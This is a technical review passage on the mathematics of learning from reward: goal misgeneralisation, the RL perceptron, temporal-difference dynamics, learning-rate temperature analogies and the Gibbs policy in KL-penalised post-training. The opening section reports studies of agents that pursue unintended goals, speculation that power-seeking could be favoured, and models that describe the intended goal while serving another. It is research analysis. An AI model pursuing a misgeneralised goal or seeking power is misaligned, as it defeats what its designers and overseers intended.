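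Researchers call this outcome *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for a goal that its designers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training.

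In these examples both goals earn the same reward throughout training, so $\delta G$ is zero and no amount of data would favour the right one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. The free energy argument implies that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal earns less reward than the right one. The maze study has some evidence for this, because agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was usually but not always near it.

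Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a related result without assuming anything about simplicity. Suppose that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return, where returns lie between 0 and 1. If the two goals conflict in a share $\varepsilon$ or less of training episodes, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can meet this standard. They proved that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. If the wrong goal is simpler, free energy would favor that policy.

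The third premise is the main point of dispute. It is easy to accept in the gridworld, where a mouse heading for the corner can mostly ignore the cheese, but much less clear for language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that human feedback matches human values closely enough for the intended behaviour to be the simplest fit to that feedback, especially in models that learned about those values in pretraining. If so, $\delta\lambda$ changes sign and simplicity helps alignment. Nobody has measured the LLCs of an aligned and a misaligned version of the same language model, so either sign is possible. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues more generally that every learning algorithm has a bias that suits some problems and not others, and that calling this bias simplicity doesn't explain why it should be a good one.

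Elliott and colleagues also speculate that acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each of many environments, so that training could favour agents that seek power, but they have no measurements for this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to being severe enough to support such arguments, and that many involve very simple systems. One known case is an agent that collects keys and neglects the chests they open, and any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. The objection about scale is fair, but the one about understanding is weaker, because a model can describe the intended goal correctly and still have been trained into behaviour that serves a different one.

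An agent may also learn more than one goal instead of a single wrong one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent trained with the cheese always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent went to the corner or to the cheese, depending on the layout. Comparing two regions of weight space, one for each goal, leaves out agents that pursue both.

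As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner, which raises $\delta G$. They proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less often than agents trained on a fixed mix, though they did not always learn the right goal. The method needs a reward that is correct on the rare levels where the goals conflict. It also makes the mix of levels depend on the agent, so the regret is no longer a fixed function of the weights and the free energy theorem does not cover this training.

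## Exactly solvable models of learning from reward

The timing of the gridworld agent's transitions seemed to depend on how often it happened to find a reward, a quantity that free energy does not contain. Statistical mechanics can include it by following the order parameters through training instead of calculating where they settle. Suppose a student network with $D$ weights sees each example once. Each update then changes the student's overlap with the teacher by an amount of order $1/D$. Over a stretch of examples that is long but still short compared with $D$, the random parts of the updates average out and the systematic parts add up. In the limit of large $D$, the overlaps follow deterministic ordinary differential equations, which can be derived without a Gibbs distribution or free energy.

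The method still requires averaging over the inputs, which is easy only if the theorist knows their distribution in advance. The solvable models of learning from reward differ mainly in which part of the feedback they omit to keep that average manageable.

### The RL perceptron

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, applied the method to a task with delayed reward. In each episode the student receives $T$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$, which are independent Gaussian vectors. It answers each with $y_i=+1$ or $-1$, the sign of $w\cdot x_i$, as if choosing between left and right. A teacher with weights $w^*$ determines the right answers, but the student never sees them. It learns only, at the end of the episode, whether all $T$ answers were right. The update is

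$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\frac{g}{T\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{T}y_i\,x_i,$$

where $g=\eta_1$ after a success and $g=-\eta_2$ after a failure. Success strengthens whatever the student did, and a penalty weakens it. A student that guesses succeeds once in $2^T$ episodes, which for $T=12$ is once in 4,096.

This rule is a simplified form of REINFORCE. The student's choices are deterministic, so the exact gradient is zero except at the boundary between the two answers, and Patel and colleagues replace it with a linear version. They checked that exact REINFORCE with a slightly random policy behaves qualitatively the same way. For $T>1$, the simplified rule's average update fails the mixed-derivative test, so it is not the gradient of any function. This is not a problem here, because without penalties the average update always turns the student towards the teacher.

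Two order parameters describe the student completely: its squared length $Q=w\cdot w/D$ and its overlap with the teacher $R=w\cdot w^*/D$ (not the expected return $R(w)$ of earlier sections). With the teacher's length set to 1, the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho=R/\sqrt Q$, and the probability of a right answer is $P=1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. If $t$ is the number of episodes divided by $D$, then

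$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1+\rho)\,P^{T-1}-\eta_2\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}},$$

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=(\eta_1+\eta_2)\sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi}}\,(1+\rho)\,P^{T-1}-2\eta_2\sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi}}+\frac{\eta_1^2P^T+\eta_2^2(1-P^T)}{T}.$$

Simulations with $D=900$ and $T=12$ follow these equations closely. They are easier to read when combined into one equation for the cosine:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\underbrace{\frac{(\eta_1+\eta_2)(1-\rho^2)\,P^{T-1}}{\sqrt{2\pi Q}}}_{\text{signal}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{\rho\,\big[\eta_1^2P^T+\eta_2^2(1-P^T)\big]}{2QT}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

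The signal contains $P^{T-1}$ because a right answer is rewarded only if the other $T-1$ answers are also right. The noise comes from the random part of each update, which pushes the student in directions unrelated to the teacher.

### Why sparse reward delays learning

Without penalties, the expected reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. This plateau lasts longer for larger $T$, and it doesn't occur when the same perceptron trains on the right answers. The difference comes from the factor $P^{T-1}$, which for $T=12$ is about 1/2,000 at the start and grows as the student improves, so learning accelerates. If $\eta_1=1$ and the student's length stays fixed at 1, reaching $\rho=0.2$ takes about two thirds of the time needed to reach $\rho=0.9$. At $\rho=0.2$, the student gets about 56 percent of single answers right.

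This plateau differs from the saddle points that Schaul and colleagues described because the signal at $\rho=0$ is tiny but nonzero, and it points in the right direction. Without penalties, both order-parameter equations contain the factor $P^{T-1}$, so rare rewards slow the student's path through $Q$ and $R$ without changing its shape. The only other effect of a larger $T$ is to reduce the noise.

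Patel and colleagues also derive the best schedules for a student of fixed length. Episodes should start short and lengthen as a power of time, which amounts to a curriculum of increasing difficulty, and the learning rate should fall as a power of time.

### Penalties and the hybrid-hard regime

Penalizing failure gives the student something to learn from in nearly every episode. This speeds up early learning in simulations, but large penalties make the student settle at a low level of accuracy.

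The equation for $\rho$ shows why. Averaged over all episodes, the sum $\sum y_ix_i$ points along the student's own weights and carries no information about the teacher. On average, failed episodes therefore carry the same information about the teacher as successful ones, with the sign reversed. A penalty raises the signal's coefficient from $\eta_1$ to $\eta_1+\eta_2$, but the signal is still multiplied by $P^{T-1}$, and the penalty adds noise in every failed episode.

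For a student of fixed length, Patel and colleagues find two kinds of regime. In the *easy* regime, the equation has one stable solution, and the student reaches it from a random start. In the *hybrid-hard* regime, it has a good and a bad stable solution, and a random start almost always leads to the bad one. With $T=13$ and $\eta_1=1$, solving the equation gives a hybrid-hard regime for penalties between about 0.25 and 0.73. At a penalty of $\eta_2=0.3$, the bad solution has $\rho\approx0.055$, which means 52 percent right answers and almost no successful episodes. The good solution has $\rho\approx0.96$ and succeeds in about 29 percent of episodes, but the student reaches it only if it starts above $\rho\approx0.33$. Above a penalty of 0.73, the good solution disappears, and the regime is again classed as easy even though the student learns a bad policy. The hybrid-hard regime is smaller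 at $T=8$ and vanishes for short enough episodes.

Just below the first threshold, the student still reaches the good solution, but slowly. The time it needs grows as an inverse power of the distance to the threshold. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Only small penalties shorten training overall.

Patel and colleagues call the jump a first-order phase transition. In the terms used here, it is a threshold in a control parameter, derived for an infinitely large system. The starting point determines which of the two solutions the student reaches, whereas in an equilibrium transition the free energy would determine it. In finite-size simulations, random fluctuations sometimes move a student from the bad solution to the good one, so results vary widely between runs.

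### Speed against accuracy

Another way to shorten the wait is to relax the criterion and reward the student when at least $n$ of 13 answers are right. The student then learns faster at first but ends up less accurate, because the reward also reinforces the wrong answers in a successful episode.

Patel and colleagues looked for this trade-off in two video games. In a modified version of *Bossfight*, the agent moves left or right to dodge projectiles and wins by surviving 100 steps. Its policy is a single layer of weights on 6,720 pixel values. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four, but eventually did better when both were tested with one life. In *Pong*, they trained a deeper network that earned a reward only by staying in the game for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps. Longer requirements slowed early learning. Later in training, the 70-step agents were improving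 faster than the 50-step agents, which were improving faster than the 30-step agents. When training stopped, the 90-step agents had not overtaken any other group. No agents had reached their final accuracy by then, so the *Pong* results mostly show the slower start and not yet the full trade-off seen in *Bossfight*.

### The missing half of the feedback

In the RL perceptron, the student's choices determine whether it earns a reward but don't affect which inputs come next. The model therefore includes only half of the feedback in reinforcement learning, because the actions of an agent in a game or a maze also affect what it sees next.

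The simplification makes the equations possible. The products $w\cdot x$ and $w^*\cdot x$ follow a joint Gaussian distribution determined by $Q$ and $R$, so every average in the derivation depends only on those two numbers. This might not hold if the student influenced its own inputs. The student also cannot get stuck the way the gridworld mouse does in its corner, because the next episode brings new inputs from the whole input space.

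Patel and colleagues give a second version of the model with two hidden states, one for inputs whose right answer is $+1$ and one for the rest. The transition probabilities between the states don't affect the equations, because the student performs equally well and learns the same amount in both. So feedback through the inputs should matter only when some situations are more rewarding or more informative than others, as they are in most real tasks.

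### Rare successes and late rewards

In the RL perceptron, a longer episode both delays the reward and makes success less likely. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate these two effects in a model where an agent pursues a target. The agent chooses a velocity in $D$ dimensions at each of $M$ time steps. At the end, it receives a reward that decreases as a Gaussian function of its distance from the target, minus a small penalty for effort. Reward is *spatially sparse* if the target is small, and *temporally sparse* if it comes only after many actions. The agent explores by adding noise of fixed strength to its velocities and learns by REINFORCE.

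In the simplest case the target never moves. Let $E$ be the squared distance between the target and the agent's average endpoint, measured in effective target widths, which include the spread from exploration. If effort costs little, then

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-c\,E\,e^{-E/2}$$

for a constant $c$. Close to the target, the error shrinks exponentially fast. Far away, the factor $e^{-E/2}$ nearly stops learning, and the learning time grows roughly like $e^{E_0/2}/E_0$, where $E_0$ is the initial error. Starting four widths away instead of two makes learning about 46 times slower (counting until the agent is within a tenth of a width), and starting six widths away makes it another 8,700 times slower. Because each extra dimension adds to the typical starting error, the time also grows exponentially with $D$.

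In simulations with 500 random seeds, the learning time stayed about the same as the number of time steps $M$ grew, in both one and two dimensions. The reward depends on the sum of the velocities, so all the actions have the same error and are corrected together. Delayed reward only adds a second phase of learning. The agent first learns to hit the target by a crooked path, then straightens the path to save effort. This second phase also converges exponentially fast.

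In the RL perceptron, by contrast, the delay grows exponentially with the number of decisions, because each additional decision halves the chance that a guessing student succeeds. In the pursuit task, Vastola and Rajan scale the initial velocities and the exploration so that adding steps doesn't change that chance. Both results are consistent with learning time depending on how often the untrained policy succeeds. The title's "not temporal" is accurate for tasks where many different action sequences lead to the reward, but would be misleading for a task like a combination lock.

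Better exploration can greatly reduce the slowdown. If the agent always explores along the line to the target, with a spread about equal to its remaining distance, the learning time grows only with the cube of the starting distance. Starting six widths away, the agent learns about 16,000 times faster than with negligible exploration. The time still grows exponentially with $D$, and the method requires knowing the target's location, which the agent is trying to learn.

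Part of the benefit remains without that knowledge in a more realistic version, where the target's position varies between episodes and the agent sees features that predict it. When these features vary strongly, the weights on them first move away from their best values. This scatters the agent's endpoints along the direction of its error, so it hits the target more often. Vastola and Rajan call this an implicit curriculum. It makes a task with more parameters easier to learn than one with fewer.

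When exploration is fixed and the target never moves, the average endpoint climbs a fixed function of the weights. An equilibrium theory could therefore predict where training ends, but not the waiting time, which is the main result. Like the RL perceptron, the pursuit model is limited because the agent's actions do not influence the target. It also gives each time step its own parameters, unlike real policies.

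### Temporal-difference learning with a frozen policy

Many algorithms learn the *value* of each state, meaning the discounted reward to expect from there on, as well as a policy. Temporal-difference learning does this step by step. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner computes the error

$$\Delta=r(s)+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat V(s),$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward and $\hat V$ is its current estimate of value. It then moves $\hat V(s)$ towards the bootstrapped target $r(s)+\gamma\hat V(s')$.

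Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, solve the case in which $\hat V$ is a sum of fixed features with weights $w$. The average update is then $-A(w-w_{\rm TD})$, where $w_{\rm TD}$ is the solution and $A=\Sigma-\gamma\Sigma_+$. $\Sigma$ holds the correlations between the features of a state, and $\Sigma_+$ holds the correlations between a state's features and those of the next state. This update is a gradient only if $A$ is symmetric, which it generally is not, because $\Sigma_+$ depends on the order in which states follow each other.

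Suppose an agent walks around three states in a fixed cycle and keeps a separate estimate for each. If the estimate for state 3 is too high, it raises the target for state 2, which raises the target for state 1, and so on around the cycle. The errors circulate while they shrink. The matrix $A$ has complex eigenvalues, so no fixed loss has this update as its gradient.

To predict learning curves, Bordelon and colleagues let the number of features and the number $B$ of episodes per update grow together. They assume that only the means and correlations of the features matter, as if the features were Gaussian. The theory tracks the covariance of the weight errors. In each step, one term shrinks this covariance and another adds noise from the limited sample of episodes. The predicted curves matched simulations in a small grid world, even with a single episode per update.

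In supervised learning, which corresponds to $\gamma=0$, the noise dies out as the fit becomes perfect, provided the features are rich enough. With $\gamma>0$ it persists, because even correct values leave an error $\Delta$ that varies with which state comes next. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the value error therefore levels off at a height proportional to $\eta\gamma^2/B$. This plateau is permanent, whereas the one in the RL perceptron is temporary. If transitions were deterministic, $\Delta$ would be zero at the solution and the plateau would disappear.

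Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the dependence on $\eta$ and $B$ in *MountainCar*, a standard test problem, using a policy trained beforehand. Lowering the learning rate over time removes the error floor. If the learning rate falls slowly, like $n^{-\chi}$ after $n$ updates, the error also falls like $n^{-\chi}$.

The theory also predicts that a value function is learned quickly if it lies mostly along strongly varying features. For this reason, a dense reward was easier to learn from than a sparse one in the grid world. *Reward shaping* adds bonuses that shift the value function by a known amount. It speeds up learning if the part left to learn lies more along the strongly varying features than the original target did, but only rescaling the target doesn't change the speed.

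In the theory of Bordelon and colleagues, one fixed policy generates all the data, and only the estimate of its value changes. They name two reasons why the data in reinforcement learning are not stationary: successive states depend on each other, and changes in the policy change which states come up. Their theory covers only the first. The RL perceptron has a changing policy but independent inputs. Bordelon and colleagues suggest next studying the case where the policy changes much more slowly than the value estimates.

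### The learning rate as a temperature

A constant learning rate has a similar effect in the RL perceptron. With $T=12$, $\eta_1=1$, no penalty and the student's length fixed at 1, the student levels off at $\rho\approx0.954$, where it gets 90 percent of single answers and about 29 percent of whole episodes right. If the student's length can grow, the same updates become smaller relative to that length, and this limit disappears. In both theories, the learning rate acts somewhat like a temperature, which keeps a physical system moving around its lowest-energy state.

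Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, make the analogy explicit for policy gradients. They start with a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two actions with noisy rewards of mean $r_1$ and $r_2$. The policy picks the first action with probability $x$, and it learns by the *natural* policy gradient, which rescales each update so that the result does not depend on how the weights encode the policy. The average change in $x$ per step is then

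$$\eta\,x(1-x)(r_1-r_2)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(1-2x)\,m,$$

where $m>0$ depends on the size and noise of the rewards. The first term favours the better action. The second pushes $x$ back towards one half, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. The same equation describes two competing genotypes under selection and mutation. A high learning rate thus keeps the policy from becoming certain. The best schedule they derive lowers the rate like $1/\sqrt t$.

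If the mean rewards are $+1$ and $-1$, both with variance 1, and $\eta=0.01$, the two terms balance when the policy picks the worse action about 0.5 percent of the time. The derivation assumes small steps, but at this point taking the worse action once changes the policy's parameter by about twice the reward, so the equation is least reliable where the policy is nearly certain.

For harder problems, Fabbricatore and Palyulin consider $p$ simultaneous choices with $K$ options each and a random reward for every combination, as when a robot hand bends several joints at once. The expected reward has the same form as the energy of a *spin glass*, a disordered magnet with many local minima. They use the replica method for large $K$ and find that a learning rate $\eta$ has the same effect on the free energy as multiplying the temperature by $\sqrt\eta$. Quartering the learning rate would halve the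 temperature, and gradually lowering the learning rate would correspond to annealing, in which slow cooling helps a material reach a low-energy state.

This result covers only problems with one state and no discounted future, and the argument holds only near nearly deterministic policies. A temperature in the strict sense also requires noise of the same strength everywhere, whereas the noise in the bandit depends on $x$. The leading noise in the bandit equation is proportional to $\eta^2$ and the leading drift to $\eta$, which suggests a temperature proportional to $\eta$ rather than to its square root. In a zero-sum game between two such learners, the policies spiral around the equilibrium, so there is no single energy function to which a temperature could apply. The temperature analogy helps explain why learning rates should fall during training, but it does not provide a Gibbs distribution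 for reinforcement learning.

### Models in which actions change later inputs

Two theories from summer 2026 include the half of the feedback that the RL perceptron omits, but neither describes an agent that learns by policy gradient.

Urbani (2026), in *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)*, studies a student whose state keeps changing over time:

$$\frac{dy}{ds}=-\mu\,y+f(y,\theta).$$

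Here $s$ is time within an episode, $\mu$ keeps the state from growing without limit, and $f$ is a random nonlinear function. The weights $\theta$ influence the state at every moment, and the state determines what happens next, so the student shapes its own later inputs. A teacher with hidden weights $\theta^*$ and the same $f$ starts from the same state, and training reduces the squared distance between the student's and teacher's final states.

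The theory must now describe the student with correlation and response functions instead of two numbers. Correlation functions compare the states at any two moments, in the same episode or in different ones, and response functions measure how a small push at one moment changes the state at another. Urbani derives a closed set of equations for these functions with *dynamical mean-field theory*, which replaces the many interacting variables with one typical variable that has noise and memory. In an example with 100 state variables and 100 weights, the numerical solution agreed well with simulations, and the student moved towards the teacher.

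The model shows that the mathematics can handle a student that controls its own trajectory, but the training is supervised. The teacher's trajectories come from a fixed distribution, and the student is given $f$ exactly, so it can calculate how its weights affected the final state by working backwards through the episode. There is no reward and nothing to explore, and the loss is a fixed function of the weights. An agent in an unknown environment has to estimate the same effect from its own trials.

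Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, come closer to a full loop. They model a population of simple robots, each with a policy that sets how it moves. Each robot computes its reward from its *memory*, a running average of what it experiences. When two robots meet, they compare rewards, and the one with the lower reward usually copies the other's policy and memory. Small random changes keep the policies diverse. A robot's policy therefore affects its reward through its motion, and rewards affect which policies spread.

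From these rules they derive an equation for the share $\phi(\mathcal P)$ of robots with policy $\mathcal P$:

$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial t}=k\,\big[\bar r(\mathcal P)-\langle\bar r\rangle\big]\,\phi+\mathcal D\,\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial\mathcal P^2},$$

where $k$ is the rate of copying, $\mathcal D$ the rate of random change and $\langle\bar r\rangle$ the population's average reward. Policies with an above-average *effective reward* $\bar r$ spread. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, except that biologists usually take the reward function as given, whereas here it follows from how the robots move and remember.

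The effective reward can differ from the one the designers chose. If the designers reward robots for keeping their memory close to a target, $\bar r(\mathcal P)$ is the reward at the average memory minus the variance of the memory. Policies that produce steadier experiences therefore have an advantage, even if they miss the target on average. In one example, robots pushed by a constant force adjust their mobility to reach a target average speed of 2, but higher mobility also makes their motion noisier. In units where the force, the noise strength and the memory rate are all 1, the robots settle at an average speed of about 1.5 when copying is slow.

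When copying is about as fast as memory, the theory predicts an optimum of about 1.1. The function that learning maximises then depends on the speed of learning, so an equilibrium theory would need a different target function for every speed. This happens in the model because robots copy each other's memories along with their policies. In simulations where they copied only the policies, the copying rate affected the time taken to reach the final mobility but not the final mobility itself.

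The simulations, with 2,000 robots in the slow-copying case, agree well with the theory. But the robots learn only by copying one another, not by their own trial and error. They also do not collide, and their policies consist of one or two numbers. Jung and colleagues expect that in real swarms, where motion, memory and copying run at similar speeds, the effective reward may depend on the history of training, and that learning could then oscillate instead of settling.

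## Post-training as reweighting by reward

Jung and colleagues' robots maximised a function that depended on how fast they learned. The usual objective for post-training a language model is simpler. With a fixed reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy has an exact formula that doesn't depend on the training algorithm or the answers sampled during training. The evidence is mixed on how close real training comes to that policy.

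### The Gibbs policy

Fix a prompt. Let $\pi_{\rm ref}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

Written out with its normalising constant $Z$, the Gibbs policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

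Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in $J$, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the Gibbs policy $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a similar proof, also without calculus. In physical terms, negative reward is the energy, $\beta$ is the temperature and $-\beta\log Z$ is the free energy.

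The formula is older than language models. Dymetman traces it to control theory, where Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently studied controllers with a KL penalty, and to Ziebart's 2010 work on reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. They argue that the penalty makes the method work. Without it, any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the objective, so the ideal model would give only the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward were perfect and exploration complete.

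*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to whole agent trajectories. This needs care when the environment involves chance, because the formula then reweights random outcomes as well as the agent's actions. Suppose a fair coin toss outside the agent's control pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At $\beta=0.5$, the reweighted distribution has heads 88 percent of the time, which no policy can achieve.

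### An equilibrium over outputs, not over weights

One setting of a network's weights can represent the Gibbs policy exactly, but not the Gibbs posterior. The policy's formula does not depend on how many other settings represent the same policy, so it contains no learning coefficient and cannot favour a simple solution over a complex one. A training run can also reach the Gibbs policy without its weights being a typical draw from any posterior.

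Feedback complicates this kind of equilibrium very little, because the reference model and the reward stay fixed during training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's answers, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, targets the same Gibbs policy. This method involves no feedback, since the answers are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so the free energy formula for supervised learning should carry over with few changes. However, the reference model may almost never produce a good answer to learn from.

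The two methods can still produce different policies if the network cannot represent the target exactly. The supervised version minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)$, which heavily penalises omitting answers that the target gives. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$, which penalises such omissions less. Fan also cautions that practical algorithms optimise approximations to $J$ and need not reach its optimum.

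### From one success in a thousand to one in two

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the reference model is right with probability $p_0$. The Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its success rate $p$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac1\beta.$$

If $p_0=0.001$, the odds start at 1 to 999. They become even when $1/\beta=\log 999\approx6.91$, or $\beta\approx0.145$. The success rate is 13 percent at $\beta=0.2$ and 96 percent at $\beta=0.1$.

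The log-odds of success rise linearly with $1/\beta$, although a plot of the success probability against $\beta$ looks like a sudden gain in ability. Plotted against $1/\beta$, the probability follows the same S-shaped curve for every $p_0$, and only the curve's position changes. A prompt that the reference model solves once in a hundred attempts reaches a success probability of one half at $\beta\approx0.218$, and one that it solves once in a million reaches it at $\beta\approx0.072$. The average over a mixed set of prompts therefore rises more gradually than the curve for any one of them.

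The Gibbs policy also keeps the reference model's relative frequencies among right answers. If the reference model reached right answers by one method twice as often as by another, the Gibbs policy does too, at every temperature. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

### When the change would be a phase transition

A true phase transition has to sharpen without limit as the system grows. The natural measure of size here is the number of tokens $N$ in an answer. Suppose that answers come in two kinds, and that the odds of the rarer kind under the reference model are $e^{-sN}$, so that they shrink by a constant factor with each extra token. If the rarer kind earns $gN$ more reward, its log-odds under the Gibbs policy are

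$$N\Big(\frac g\beta-s\Big).$$

These are zero at $\beta=g/s$ for every length, and their slope grows with $N$. The range of $\beta$ over which the policy switches from one kind to the other therefore shrinks like $1/N$. As $N\to\infty$ the switch becomes a jump, which physicists would call a first-order transition.

A single reward of 0 or 1 for the whole answer does not grow with $N$. The log-odds are then $1/\beta-sN$, and the crossing point $\beta=1/(sN)$ moves towards zero as answers get longer. At any fixed $\beta$, the rarer kind becomes hopelessly rare in long answers. With $s=0.07$ and $g=0.01$, the share of the rarer kind rises from 10 to 90 percent as $\beta$ falls through these ranges:

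| Tokens | Reward of 0.01 per token | Single reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.208 to 0.109 | 0.208 to 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.147 to 0.139 | 0.0147 to 0.0139 |
| 10,000 | 0.1433 to 0.1424 | 0.00143 to 0.00142 |

The ranges for the single reward differ from the others only by a factor of $N/100$. Lowering $\beta$ in proportion to $1/N$ has the same effect as raising the reward in proportion to $N$, so it would produce a sharpening transition even with the single reward.

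A reward that grows with length isn't enough by itself to produce a transition. If the model chooses each token independently and earns a separate reward for each, the share of right tokens follows the smooth S-curve above at any answer length. A transition also requires the tokens to depend on one another, so that an answer is mostly of one kind or the other. This could happen if every later step depended on an early choice of method. RLVR usually gives one reward per answer at a fixed or zero $\beta$, so for a single prompt this theory predicts a smooth crossover. A transition is more plausible for an agent that earns rewards throughout a long task.

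### The policy cliff

At $\beta=0$, a tiny change in reward can cause a large change in the optimal policy, even when answers are short. Suppose two phrasings of an answer earn the same reward, and the policy always uses the first. If a developer adds a millionth of a point to the reward for the second, the only optimal policy always uses the second.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this for tasks with many steps. The proof raises the long-run value of one tied action by $\varepsilon$, then derives a reward function that produces the new values. This reward differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. However small $\varepsilon$ is, a policy that divided its choices equally among $m$ tied actions must move $(m-1)/m$ of its probability to that action. The best achievable return changes by at most the change in reward divided by $1-\gamma$,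 so when $\varepsilon$ is small, the return barely changes even though the policy changes abruptly.

An entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$ removes the jump. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, Xu proves that the probability which moves is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

The bound is infinite at $\gamma=1$, the usual choice in post-training. But if we treat a whole answer as one action, the factor $1-\gamma$ drops out and the bound becomes $\delta/2\alpha$. The same bound holds for a KL penalty, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. Xu describes that penalty as a tie-breaker that favours whichever tied answer is most probable under the reference model.

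Regularisation makes the best policy continuous in the reward, but a small change in reward can still change the policy a lot. If two equally likely answers have the same reward and the reward for one increases by 0.001, its probability rises from 50 to 50.25 percent at $\alpha=0.1$, and to 99.995 percent at $\alpha=0.0001$.

Xu uses the cliff to explain a range of failures, such as models that get the answer right but ignore the requested format. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem is about optimal policies, and no training run reaches one. If training follows the exact policy gradient from fixed initial weights for a fixed time, the resulting policy changes continuously with the reward. So a tiny bonus should change the policy substantially only after a very long run.

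### Training that stops early

Many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. Formally their optimum is at $\beta=0$, but developers stop long before reaching it. In an idealised case, stopping early has exactly the same effect as a penalty. The natural policy gradient, which the previous section introduced for the two-armed bandit, multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ in a step of size $\eta$ and then renormalises. After $t$ steps the policy is

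$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{\eta t\,r(y)},$$

which is the Gibbs policy at $\beta=1/(\eta t)$. Training passes through the Gibbs policies in order, from high temperature to low, and the stopping time sets the temperature. This fits a practical observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a given KL distance.

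The ordinary policy gradient instead changes an answer's weight in proportion to how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a policy has one weight for each of three answers. Two are right, with reference probabilities of 2 and 1 percent, and the third is wrong. The Gibbs policy keeps the ratio between the two right answers at 2 to 1 throughout. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio grows to about 6 to 1 when the model is right half the time and about 16 to 1 when it is right 90 percent of the time. With a KL penalty, the ratio would return to 2 to 1, but only if training continued long enough.

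This difference is hard to see in the measurements developers usually plot. When both policies are right half the time, the KL divergence from the reference is 1.12 nats for the policy trained with the ordinary gradient and 1.08 for the Gibbs policy (a nat is the unit of KL divergence and entropy when logarithms are natural). Two runs with nearly the same reward and KL divergence can therefore differ substantially in the variety of their answers.

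The same problem affects a regularity that Korbak and colleagues said their account did not yet explain. In earlier experiments with human feedback, reward had grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The Gibbs policy gives this relation if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model. With standard deviation $\sigma$, reweighting raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. No policy can achieve a higher mean reward at the same divergence. A run well below this curve is therefore not following the Gibbs policies, but a run close to it may not be following them either, as the three-answer example shows.

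### A potential in an agent's choices

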